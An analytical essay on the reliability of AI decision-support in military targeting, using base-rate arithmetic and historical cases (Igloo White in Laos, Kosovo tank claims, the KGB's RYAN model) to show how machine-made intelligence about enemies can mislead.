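# Can machine-generated intelligence about an enemy be trusted? The limits of AI in military targeting

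## What a machine-made claim about an enemy is, and what trusting it requires

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack and matching a weapon or other means to each target. Much of the work is reading intelligence, such as photographs, radar returns, intercepted calls and informants' reports. A decision-support system is software that sorts this material and proposes targets or assessments, while a human formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. Developers have since moved towards training them on data, so they extract patterns from past examples and apply them to new cases. The United States has used AI systems of this kind to speed up targeting in its war against Iran, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experimental study of how people weigh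 advice from algorithms and from human analysts.

Such a system makes claims about the enemy. A claim may be modest (there is an object at these coordinates) or far-reaching (this man is a fighter, this state is preparing to attack). Trusting a claim means acting on it without first establishing the facts some other way, and in targeting that can mean dropping a bomb. Whether the trust is warranted depends on how the system arrived at the claim and how often similar claims turn out to be right.

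### From raw data to a strike

Suppose an army is looking for members of an armed group in a city of 100,000 people and has access to phone records.

Someone first has to decide whose phones to record, in which districts and for how long. A member of the enemy group who carries no phone will never appear in the data, while a shopkeeper on a closely watched street will appear every day.

The program then needs examples to learn from, so analysts label some records as members' and others as non-members'. Ideally the labels are ground truth, meaning facts established independently of the system. In a war they may be only the analysts' own earlier judgments, and a program trained on them learns to reproduce those judgments, including the mistakes. Because a phone record does not show membership, developers choose proxies, measurable features that stand in for what they want to know. Frequent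 changes of phone might serve as a proxy for belonging to an armed group, though people who buy cheap second-hand phones also change them often.

Next the program scores every resident by resemblance. Such a system recommends targets by finding similarities between its information on the population and its training data, according to *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024), an opinion post by a lawyer on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Using a hypothetical system rather than a documented one, she worries that a remote link, such as having attended the same school as an enemy commander, might be enough for the system to recommend someone as a target.

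The system flags a person only when their score passes a threshold that someone has set. If the army lowers the threshold, the system will find more real members of the group but also flag more people who have nothing to do with it. Data can't settle where the threshold should be, because that depends on how many wrong names the army will accept for each right one. Commanders who want a fixed number of targets per week can also move the threshold without ever discussing the errors that would result.

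Nomination is the step at which a person, object or place becomes a proposed target. Wood and colleagues separate software that only processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, and note that both can make the same mistake. A wrong entry in an intelligence summary still has to pass through an analyst's reasoning before it hurts anybody, but a wrong nomination already has the form of a recommendation to strike.

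Armed forces differ in how they handle a target after nomination. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a statement of US doctrine, sets out a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons and other capabilities, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. During target development, staff open an electronic folder for each nominated entity and fill it with intelligence. Intelligence agencies may then vet the nomination. The Joint Chiefs reserve this optional step for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or of dual civilian and military use, since vetting everything would overload the agencies. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies respond unfavourably. A board or similar body then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war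 and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools.

A validation board works from the target folder. If the folder describes a building as a barracks, the board will ask whether striking a barracks is lawful and useful, but it may have no independent way to check whether the building is one. Colleagues have already chosen the data, labels, proxies and threshold, and a reviewer who is given only a name and a score cannot see those choices.

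Battle damage assessment is the estimate, made after a strike, of what the weapon hit and destroyed. In US doctrine, the initial assessment confirms the impact and gives a first estimate of the damage. It can show that a house has collapsed, but that does not establish whether the man inside belonged to the armed group.

### Four kinds of claim

Claims about an enemy differ in how far they go beyond what a sensor records.

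A claim that an object is present requires little inference from the sensor data. A radar return or a warm patch in an infrared image can be noise, but a second sensor or a patrol can usually confirm whether the object is there.

The sensor records an object's shape and heat. A person or program needs to know what tanks look like from above, in shadow, under netting or half behind a wall to identify the object as a tank. They can still be wrong, because a good decoy has the shape and heat of a tank. But a tank is a physical thing, so anyone who can walk up to the object can check whether it is one.

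A status claim says what someone or something counts as, such as that a man is a fighter or a building is military. No sensor observes status directly. Under the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, the 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can look the same on a satellite image whether it is full of pupils or soldiers. Status also changes, since civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a correct label may be wrong a few days later.

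Targeting depends on status claims throughout. The Joint Chiefs define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary, and performing a function for someone is not a visible property. NATO's broader definition covers areas, structures, objects, persons and groups of people. The same difficulty arises with the term "positive identification". The Joint Chiefs define it as identification from observed target characteristics, through visual recognition, electronic signals or other physics-based techniques. Viveros Álvarez uses it to mean reasonable certainty that a proposed target is legitimate. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for a tank in open country, but an analyst who has a clear view of a man's face in a market and a match to his phone could fully satisfy the physical definition and still have no good reason to think he is a fighter.

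The claim that a state intends to attack goes furthest beyond the observable evidence. Analysts can observe troop movements and fuel deliveries, but these are also consistent with an exercise, a bluff or a defensive alert, and the leaders may not yet have decided. If no attack comes, the warning may have been false, or the enemy may have called the attack off. States also prepare to attack one another too rarely for anyone to collect the thousands of comparable cases needed to estimate an error rate.

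### The arithmetic of rare targets

For claims that do come in large numbers, four quantities describe how a system performs.

- The base rate, p, is the share of the searched population that really has the property.
- Recall, r, is the share of the real cases that the system finds.
- The false positive rate, f, is the share of people or things without the property that the system flags all the same.
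- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct. One minus precision is the share of flags that are wrong.

A commander looking at a flagged name needs the precision, and it follows from the other three. In a population of N people, pN have the property and the system flags prN of them. The remaining (1 − p)N do not have it, and the system flags (1 − p)fN of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags. N cancels out:

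precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one in 1,000 residents of the invented city belongs to the armed group, and the system flags 90% of members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 residents, it flags 90 of the 100 members and 999 of the 99,900 non-members. Only 90 of the 1,089 people on the list belong to the group, a precision of about 8%.

The same system classifies 99% of the residents correctly, so its makers could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, though a program that flagged nobody would score 99.9%. Even if the system found every member, its precision would reach only 9%. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more. For half of the flags to be correct, that rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

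Precision also depends on where the army uses the system. In a camp where one man in ten is a member, the same recall and false positive rate give a precision of 91%. The software therefore has no single precision, and a figure from one place is a poor guide to precision in a place with a different base rate.

The formula also applies to human informants. A villager who recognises members nine times in ten and wrongly accuses one neighbour in a hundred would do no better if an army asked him about everyone in the city. But an informant usually names a few people he has some reason to suspect, and that group has a higher base rate than the city. Software makes it easy to score the whole population, where the base rate is lowest.

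A second source can make a weak flag more reliable if it is independent. Suppose an agent checks all 1,089 names with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate as the program, and his mistakes are unrelated to the program's. He would confirm 81 members and about 10 others, raising precision to 89%. If he relies on the same phone records, his errors will tend to fall on the same people, and the improvement may disappear.

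Intuition also fails for systems that count suspicious coincidences, as Pollanen (2025) shows in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*. He imagines a system that monitors 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But an innocent person matches five of the 1,000 on average, and the chance of matching at least 15 is about 0.0226%. A system that flags everyone who does so would produce about 226 false alerts in a city of one million innocent people.

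That false positive rate is far below the 1% of the earlier example, but it holds only if everyone leaves the same amount of data. If a closely watched district doubles a resident's expected chance matches from five to ten, Pollanen's formula puts the chance of a false flag at about 8%, more than 350 times the original rate. His model is a simplification. It treats matches as independent and analyses only innocent people, so it gives no estimate of recall. For war, its most important result is the sensitivity to exposure, because armies watch some neighbourhoods much more closely than others.

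Many systems attach a confidence to each claim. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. A system that is well calibrated in a test can be poorly calibrated in the field. Suppose the invented system reports 99% confidence with each flag. If developers test it on equal numbers of members and non-members, 99% of its flags will be correct and it will look perfectly calibrated, but in the city only 8% of its flags will be correct.

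This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it processes once deployed. Other things besides the base rate can shift. Wood and colleagues give the example of software that transcribes and summarises intercepted speech, which may treat a harmless local expression as suspicious if it was not trained on the dialect.

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers who are in doubt must treat a person as a civilian (Article 50) and presume that a place normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use (Article 52). Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military, and forces must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. The ICRC text attaches no percentage to "doubt".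 According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the United States and Iran signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. None of the three is therefore a party to it, though customary law may still impose obligations on them.

### Two meanings of "objective"

People who defend machine-made intelligence sometimes call it objective, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. A result can be objective because a fixed procedure produced it, so the same input gives the same output no matter who is on duty or what mood they are in. A claim can also be objective in the sense that it is true, as when a building identified as a barracks really is one.

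*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) deals with the procedural meaning. The law of targeting leaves much to the judgment of a "reasonable commander", a standard too open for software to apply. Someone has to convert that judgment into numerical parameters, and Vestner argues that the law itself will tend to become more definite as armed forces do so. The resulting consistency is valuable because it reduces the variation between a tired analyst and a fresh one, and gives investigators a rule they can inspect if the armed force discloses it.

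But a fixed procedure can make the same mistake every time. The invented system applies one rule to all 100,000 residents, and most of the names on its list are wrong. Personal judgment also still affects the result through the labels and the threshold, where a reviewer is less likely to look for it.

### When trust is warranted

We have good reason to trust a system's claims about an enemy only if the claims can be checked against ground truth that is independent of the system, the system has been tested under conditions like those in which it is used, it still performs well when the enemy tries to deceive it, and users can detect its errors in time. Informants and human analysts should be held to the same standards, which they often fail to meet.

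Nobody can calculate precision without independent ground truth. If staff record the dead man as a fighter after each strike because the system had flagged him, their records will show a precision of 100%, however many of the dead were civilians. Strike records also contain only flagged cases, so to measure recall, someone has to investigate a sample of the people the system passed over.

Distribution shift makes realistic tests necessary, even for a system trained on a large dataset. Wood and colleagues discuss a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm reportedly learned from more than 800,000 image frames, which at cinema speed is less than ten hours of film. The comparison is somewhat unfair because, as they concede, the developers probably chose the frames with care. A buyer can't learn from either number whether the frames include snow, smoke or vehicles under netting. Viveros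 Álvarez adds that some systems keep learning from incoming data, so a success rate measured one month may no longer apply the next. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already warn weapons planners against assuming that an estimate of a weapon's effectiveness in one set of circumstances will hold in another.

In war, unlike in most other uses of statistical screening, the enemy tries to deceive the system. Additional Protocol I lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation among the ruses it does not prohibit, so an army has to expect them even from an opponent that obeys the law. Camouflage lowers recall and decoys raise the false positive rate. An enemy who discovers a proxy can easily do both. If most members of the armed group learn that changing phones attracts attention, they will stop, while people who buy second-hand phones will carry on as before. If recall falls from 90% to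 10% and the false positive rate stays at 1%, the precision of the invented system drops from 8% to 1%. The number of flags barely changes, from 1,089 to 1,009, so operators could not tell from their screen that precision had fallen.

Even a system with a high error rate can be useful if people catch the errors before anyone acts on them. An army could treat the 1,089 names as a list of people to investigate, which would narrow its search from one in 1,000 to one in twelve. To catch the errors, reviewers need evidence that did not go into the score, the authority to reject a nomination, and time. At an hour per name, the list would take one analyst 27 weeks. Reviewers may also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving enough weight to contrary evidence. Urgency makes review harder. For targets that appear at short notice, usually within the current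 24 hours of operations, the Joint Chiefs ask for the same general standards of diligence but accept that staff may know less detail about the target before a strike. An error found in the battle damage assessment can correct later nominations, but by then the strike may already have killed the wrong person.

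## Counting destroyed trucks and tanks in Laos and Kosovo

From 1968 to 1972 the US Air Force tried to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads, paths and waterways through southern Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South. It used Igloo White, a system of sensors, relay aircraft and computers, to find trucks. After each campaign its headquarters reported how many trucks the bombing had destroyed, but almost nobody could go and check.

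The idea came from the Jason Summer Study of 1966, in which scientists proposed an electronic barrier to Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, who had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam itself. The sensors, the method of delivering them by air and the monitoring equipment all needed more engineering, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, puts the cost of the surveillance equipment alone at $1.68 billion.

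Aircraft dropped strings of sensors along known roads. Seismic sensors stuck in the ground and registered vibration, while acoustic sensors hung in the trees and picked up sound. When a truck passed, the sensors transmitted one after another to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed the signals to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand. Staff there inferred from the pattern of signals that a convoy was moving, and in which direction. They usually passed its position to a pilot on patrol or to a gunship, a cargo plane fitted with cannon and with infrared and television sensors. Under a procedure called Commando Bolt, they also estimated when the convoy would reach a chosen point on the road, and fighter-bombers used a radio navigation system to bomb that point's coordinates at night.

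In 1969 General William Westmoreland, then the Army's Chief of Staff, predicted an automated battlefield within ten years. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (Suchman, 2025) quotes his prediction and calls Igloo White, a system used to detect trucks in Laos, an "infamous failure". But it detected trucks better than that phrase suggests. One general who inspected the centre found it tracking vehicles with a delay of less than five minutes. Another, Chester Butcher, who had commanded the unit that ran it, complained only that it confirmed what pilots already knew.

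Counting the trucks was harder. A driver who stopped for fuel or repairs left the sensor field, then set off the sensors again when he resumed his trip. An Air Force captain, Eugene Taylor, studied four nights in March 1971 and concluded that at most 59.5% of the activations came from trucks the system had not already counted that evening. The sensors also missed every truck on undiscovered roads. Commando Bolt worked only if the trucks kept a steady speed and the sensors lay exactly where the map showed them. One of the centre's last commanders thought a bomb was extremely unlikely to land close enough to do damage, and the general in charge of air operations doubted that anyone could prove Commando Bolt had destroyed a single truck.

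### From an explosion to a ton of rice

The Seventh Air Force, the headquarters in Saigon that ran the campaign, had to judge the results of strikes on targets hidden under trees, mostly at night. An Air Force report from the time, put online as CHECO (2020), calls aircrew reports "the only available measure of strike results". Over seven months, crews claimed 338 trucks from the 2,586 strikes on moving trucks that the report discusses.

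The rule for counting a truck as destroyed changed between 1968 and 1971, but neither version involved anyone inspecting the truck. In the 1968–69 campaign, a truck counted as destroyed if a gunship immobilised it, even with a single 20-mm shell, but only as damaged if a bomb tipped it over. By November 1971, analysts listed a truck as destroyed only if it exploded or burned.

Analysts then converted these events into estimates of lost cargo. In the first campaign they counted a destroyed truck as 2.09 tons of supplies and a damaged one as 0.52 tons. In 1969–70 they counted one ton for a truck heading south and nothing for a truck heading north, which they assumed was empty. They counted a secondary explosion, one that a bomb sets off in something on the ground, as 750 pounds of supplies until 24 March 1970 and as 1,000 pounds afterwards. Crews attacking depots and truck parks could not see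 the results of 35% of their sorties. Yet the headquarters reported that 66,196 tons had started down the trail that season and that bombing had destroyed 31,954 of them.

For a time it counted the dead the same way. Analysts assumed that air attack, directly or by destroying food and medicine, had killed 5% of the soldiers marching south. They added an estimate of how many people were near each truck, gun or depot when the bombs fell, and arrived at 20,723 deaths. Nalty calls this metaphysics rather than mathematics. The practice fell into disuse, but the method for counting cargo remained in use.

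The largest truck count came in the dry season of 1970–71, when the Seventh Air Force claimed 20,926 trucks destroyed or damaged. Its own intelligence analysts in Thailand estimated that about 3,375 trucks were working in southern Laos at any one time. Repeat hits could explain some of the gap, because mechanics could repair a damaged truck and a gunship could hit it again the following week. But roughly half of the claims were for trucks destroyed outright, and North Vietnam had imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force who thought the campaign had succeeded, later admitted that the claims had at times been twice the enemy's whole inventory. New criteria eventually cut the season's total by about 1,500 trucks.

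Leonard Sullivan, a senior Pentagon research official, estimated that if the claims were right, there should have been at least ten wrecked trucks for every mile of road and trail. Photographs showed nothing like that. Gunship crews who had watched the fires found this hard to accept. One pilot insisted that rock piles do not burn like that, though he conceded that reconnaissance the next day usually found nothing, which he attributed to fast repair and clearance. His explanation could be right for many trucks, but it also meant that an empty road counted as evidence of a kill.

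### What the North Vietnamese did about it

The Americans could measure the effects of some countermeasures. As gunships became more dangerous in full darkness, the trail's operators moved traffic to dusk and dawn, when the gunships' sensors worked less well and gunners on the ground could see the black aircraft against the sky. By the end of the 1971–72 campaign, almost a quarter of sensor activations came in daytime. Engineers also built bypasses around the sensor strings, so the centre had to keep planting new strings.

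There is also fairly good evidence that aircrews were deceived. Crews and analysts described dummy trucks made of rocks and logs, charred hulks left by the roadside to draw attention away from vehicles that mechanics could still repair, and fires lit to blind infrared equipment. A dummy truck could draw a bomb and, if the crew reported a hit, add one to the count of destroyed trucks.

The evidence is thinner for other measures. One gunship veteran was convinced that the North Vietnamese plotted his aircraft's course from listening posts and had gunners fire a single round to warn convoys, but he inferred this from the air. The best-known trick, playing recordings of truck noise to the acoustic sensors, should be treated as an anecdote, because Nalty mentions it only with a "perhaps". A North Vietnamese general, Dinh Duc Thieu, said his side believed it could tell a sensor drop from a bombing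 run by the shallower dive and the object's slower fall. Once soldiers knew roughly where a sensor lay, they could destroy, avoid or deceive it. But nothing suggests that faked truck noise accounts for much of the overcount, and the headquarters counted real explosions loosely enough to explain it.

### Checks that were not independent

The Air Force knew that people doubted its figures, and it tried to check them. Most of the checks used the same evidence as the claims.

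Of the 159 people who answered a questionnaire on the value of the sensors after the first campaign, 35% called the intelligence entirely accurate and only 4% said it had been wrong as much as half the time. They were the system's users and operators, including aircrew, headquarters staff and members of the unit that ran the sensors, and most had no way of finding out when the intelligence was wrong.

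Videotape was a better method. Gunship crews recorded the images from their television and infrared sensors, and interpreters later reviewed the tapes. They could confirm at most half of the reported hits, partly because fires and explosions blinded the cameras. Even a confirmed hit did not necessarily mean that the truck was destroyed.

In 1971 planners checked the estimates for the previous four campaigns, wet seasons included, by adding them up. By these figures, 135,360 tons of cargo had entered the trail. Bombing had destroyed 99,494 tons, the people running and defending the trail had consumed 53,304, and 15,290 had reached South Vietnam and Cambodia. Those three amounts total 168,088 tons, 32,728 more than went in. Unless a very large stockpile had existed beforehand, at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

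The planners doubted the figure for destroyed supplies because it rested on the most assumptions, and they cut it by more than a third. A cut of 33% would have made the figures balance with nothing left in store, so the slightly larger cut left a small reserve. They acknowledged that the tonnages were an index of effects, not true weights. They were also reassured that the new total roughly matched an estimate from the centre in Thailand. But the centre had counted the trucks that entered each stretch of road and failed to leave it, then subtracted those that aircrews reported destroyed. Both estimates therefore depended on the same sensors and the same crews, so their agreement was weak evidence that either was accurate.

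The planners concluded from the corrected figures that North Vietnam had stockpiles for about a month of sustained combat and could not significantly increase the fighting by its main forces during the American withdrawal. North Vietnam invaded South Vietnam with tanks and heavy artillery on 30 March 1972.

Momyer had treated the quiet spring of 1971 as conclusive proof that the bombing worked. After the invasion, Herman Gilster, an Air Force analyst, suggested that North Vietnam might have attacked because the bombing was depleting its stocks, which would soon have been too low to fight with. That is possible, but if a quiet year and a major offensive both count as signs of success, analysts can no longer use the enemy's behaviour to check their estimate of the bombing's effect.

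Independent evidence was scarce and hard to use. The Central Intelligence Agency ran teams of local men who watched the roads on foot. In July 1969, when rain and cloud had made the trail look almost closed from the air, the teams found moderate traffic on one of its routes. The next month, a team walked into a camouflaged truck park with 52 trucks in it. Air Force commanders complained that the reports came late and that they could not bomb an area while a team was there. No one who answered the questionnaire named the teams as the main influence on their planning.

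The agency dismissed the Seventh Air Force's tonnages as a "numbers game" and did not propose a corrected total. It judged the bombing by whether enemy forces in the South still had enough supplies to fight when they chose, and it thought they did. After the Seventh Air Force found that it had underestimated the season's incoming cargo by 38%, an interagency group in Washington also criticized the method, arguing in 1970 that a system open to adjustments of that size was fundamentally doubtful.

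Sceptical analysts could also be wrong. In Cambodia, CIA analysts had estimated that 7,100 tons of ordnance were delivered through the port of Sihanoukville, while the US military command in Saigon had estimated 17,800. After a change of government in 1970, Cambodian officers handed over the shipping papers. According to an article published by the CIA, these showed that the sceptics had repeatedly underestimated the deliveries. The papers were an independent check because they had not been produced to estimate anything, and no such records existed for the trucks in Laos.

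### Tanks in Kosovo

A similar dispute followed NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbian forces in Kosovo. The Serbs had camouflaged their vehicles and set out decoys. NATO gave figures during the war, and again that September, for the tanks it had hit. In 2000 Newsweek reported a far lower count, and NATO defended its method.

A convincing decoy can distort the damage assessment as well as the choice of target. If a pilot or an image classifier mistakes a dummy for a tank, an assessor who watches the recording will see the same dummy, then an explosion, and may count a destroyed tank.

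In Kosovo, unlike in Laos, investigators could search the ground after the Serbian withdrawal. But the wrecks they found could undercount the tanks hit, because an army can tow wrecks away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots report hitting 100 tanks, of which 60 were decoys, 10 were misses and 30 were real tanks. If the army tows away 20 of the 30, investigators will find 10 wrecks, a third of the true number, while the pilots' figure is more than three times the true number. Finding few wrecks therefore does not by itself refute a claim of many hits. Whoever makes the claim still has to show that the missing targets were real tanks, and a recording from the attacking aircraft is poor evidence of that.

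### The costs that a wrong count can hide

Sullivan did not believe the claimed truck kills in Laos, but he thought the bombing was hurting North Vietnam. He argued that gasoline trucks with radiators and rubber tyres are easy to disable, and that a disabled truck may be more of a burden than a destroyed one because it ties up mechanics and spare vehicles. The bombing also forced the enemy to keep anti-aircraft crews and road gangs along the trail, who ate food and used material that would otherwise have gone south. The bombing could have had these effects even if the claimed kills were several times too high.

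The interagency group accepted that the campaign hurt North Vietnam but doubted that the harm was severe. North Vietnam's allies paid for the replacement trucks, and they spent far less on them than the United States spent on the electronic barrier. The group estimated that running and defending the trail took no more than 10% of North Vietnam's armed forces.

Later estimates of the bombing's effect on supplies were also modest. George Keegan, who had been the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968–69 and remained proud of its methods, later said that air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15% of the enemy's logistics. Thomas Thayer, who had led a Pentagon office that analysed the war, thought that the bombing probably did limit how much fighting North Vietnam could sustain in the South, but that the limit was high because its forces needed so few supplies. He estimated that more than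 two-thirds of the cargo that started down the trail reached the battlefield, whereas the Seventh Air Force had put the share at 11.7% for the 1970–71 season.

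## The Soviet computer model of a Western first strike

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and intelligence service, tried to judge whether the United States intended to launch a surprise nuclear attack. Nobody could inspect that intention the way someone with enough access could have counted the trucks in Laos or the tanks in Kosovo. The KGB used a computer model that compared the strength of the two superpowers, together with a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing to strike.

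The search was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, with a V for "surprise". The KGB worked on it with the Stasi, the East German Ministry of State Security, from 1981 to 1989, according to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, an introduction by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer to translated files from the two services.

The main public account of the model is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the US government declassified, with cuts, in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It never saw the model's individual data elements, so its description is second-hand.

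### A score for Soviet strength

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It was meant to track the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making committee, that it could no longer assess that balance without such a model.

Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted elements. They reportedly chose the military, political and economic factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

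The program fixed the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and gave Soviet power as a percentage of it. Its experts believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, and that 70 would provide a desirable margin. They considered the country dangerously inferior below 40. The only actual score in the board's report is 45, for 1984.

Reports based on the model went to the Politburo once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores, and the model apparently had no link to military operational plans.

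This kind of score can fall even if Soviet forces don't change. If the Soviet Union scores 60 and American power grows by a third while Soviet power stays the same, the score drops to 45. If American power grows by half, the score drops to 40. That growth could come from new missiles or from a boom in consumer goods.

Combining everything into one number also hides what has changed. Suppose a simpler model, with invented figures, weights the economy and the armed forces equally, and the Soviet Union scores 40 for its economy and 80 for its armed forces, giving an overall score of 60. That score falls to 45 if the economic score drops to 10, and also if the military score drops to 50. Only the drop in the military score directly weakens the forces that would have to survive an attack and strike back. The Soviet model made this problem worse by using factors from the Second World War. Labour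 and natural resources matter in a long war that depends on production, but they do little for a country in the half hour or less between a missile's launch and its arrival.

### From strength to intention

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack if it gained decisive overall superiority. Without this assumption, the model only measured relative strength. The program could calculate that Soviet power stood at 45% of American power, but it did not account for what an American president wanted.

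No one could test the thresholds either, because no nuclear power had ever launched a first strike on another. The closest thing to a test was the period before 1949, when the United States was the only nuclear power and did not attack the Soviet Union, which counted against the premise. The same lack of cases makes it hard to check a language model's judgment of an adversary today.

Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB until 1982 and then led the country, drew a different conclusion from similar facts in July 1981. He told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, and that it sought superiority so it could declare "checkmate" without fighting. The historian Simon Miles quotes the remark from Stasi files in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). That spring, according to the board, Andropov had told a KGB conference that the new US administration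 was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He may have changed his mind or adapted his words to his audience. American rearmament was consistent with both readings, so a falling score could not show which was correct.

An attacker's intentions also depend on what the victim could do in return. Based on American simulations, the board thought the model would have shown that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. That is a serious shortfall for a general planning to win a war, but roughly 1,500 warheads would still hit the attacker. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff and one of the harshest public critics of American policy, wrote in September 1983 that the defending side would always have enough weapons left to cause unacceptable damage, and that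 only "suicides" would count on striking first.

Some of the data on Western capabilities was also wrong. NATO was about to deploy the Pershing II missile in West Germany. Its range of 1,800 km was too short to reach Moscow from there, but Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 km. Soviet planners therefore calculated that the missile would cut their warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes.

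Soviet leaders could also have taken the score as a reason to attack. According to the board's summary, the program would warn them when Soviet strength had declined so far that a pre-emptive strike might be justified. Soviet military writings held that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first had an overwhelming advantage. Under that doctrine, leaders who misread a low score as a sign that the United States intended to attack would have had a motive to strike first.

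### Reports that officers did not believe

In 1981 Andropov made strategic warning the KGB's top priority. He ordered a special institute within the service to prepare the first instructions for officers abroad by November, despite its protests that it needed more time. Some officers thought the haste produced badly conceived requirements. In February 1983 headquarters sent a standing assignment to its stations in NATO countries, including London. The stations had to report every two weeks, even when they had nothing new.

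The list of things to watch grew long. Miles's examples from the files include unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. The board's examples include the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings.

A government preparing for nuclear war might well do such things, but many of them also happen in peacetime. When a local campaign in Britain appealed for blood donors, the London station reported it because it was required to report evidence of blood drives. In March 1984 headquarters praised the station's work and singled out the blood-donor report as especially interesting.

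Bayes' theorem shows how little such a report was worth. The odds that the West is preparing an attack, once a report has arrived, equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

P(report, if the West is preparing an attack) / P(report, if it is not)

An officer with orders to report blood drives will find one to report whether or not an attack is coming. The probability of a report is close to one in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is too, and a report should hardly change the odds of an attack. Suppose that headquarters starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 and wrongly believes that each report is three times as likely if an attack is coming. If it then receives five reports of ordinary events and treats them as independent, it will raise the odds to 243 to 1,000, which takes the probability of an attack from about 0.1% to about 20%.

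Much of what is known about the London station comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for the British. None of the political officers who worked on the requirement believed an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They kept sending alarming material because headquarters demanded it. Gordievsky later wrote that stations had to report such information even when they doubted it.

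The form of the reports hid those doubts. KGB stations customarily left out their specific sources, and the London officers did not explain ambiguous information. The London station sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. Readers at headquarters could easily mistake a press story for secret intelligence, or two reports of the same exercise for independent confirmation.

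The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board calls the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders asked for more reports and the reports made them more worried. Some of the misleading material may have come from American agencies. The FBI noted that these agencies had handed over documents on military programmes and strategies in some double-agent operations, and that a reader could take the documents as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack.

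The KGB thought better indicators would help. In August 1984 it told the Stasi about a new system that would rely on "objective" indicators that would be hard to manipulate, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of the East German record of the talks. Such indicators could protect against an enemy who plants false signs, but real events unrelated to an attack could still mislead analysts unless someone also recorded how often each indicator appeared in an ordinary month. By 1986 the list had 292 indicators, so some would probably appear by chance in any quiet fortnight, like the coincidental matches in Pollanen's imagined surveillance system.

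Stasi memoranda contain hints that some people inside the system worried about a lack of "clear-headedness about the entire RYaN complex", according to Unredacted (2014), a blog on declassified documents. The same files show that the KGB received money for 300 new positions for the monitoring.

### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

The dispute centres on Able Archer 83, an exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The board thought Soviet military leaders might have seriously feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. It pointed to more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights, a halt to nearly all other flying from 4 to 10 November, the movement of nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them, and a heightened alert among air forces in East Germany and Poland. It had little doubt that the Soviets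 were worried, but conceded that the depth of their concern was "difficult to gauge". US intelligence had seen no large-scale war preparations.

Miles argues from East European archives and interviews with former Soviet officials that the leadership never expected an attack. The Stasi's best-placed spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war, and East German officers knew the script of the exercise beforehand. The Politburo's first meeting afterwards dealt only with domestic business, although it had held an emergency session in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Miles also notes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. Commanders who feared a real strike under cover of the exercise would hardly have ended the alert then.

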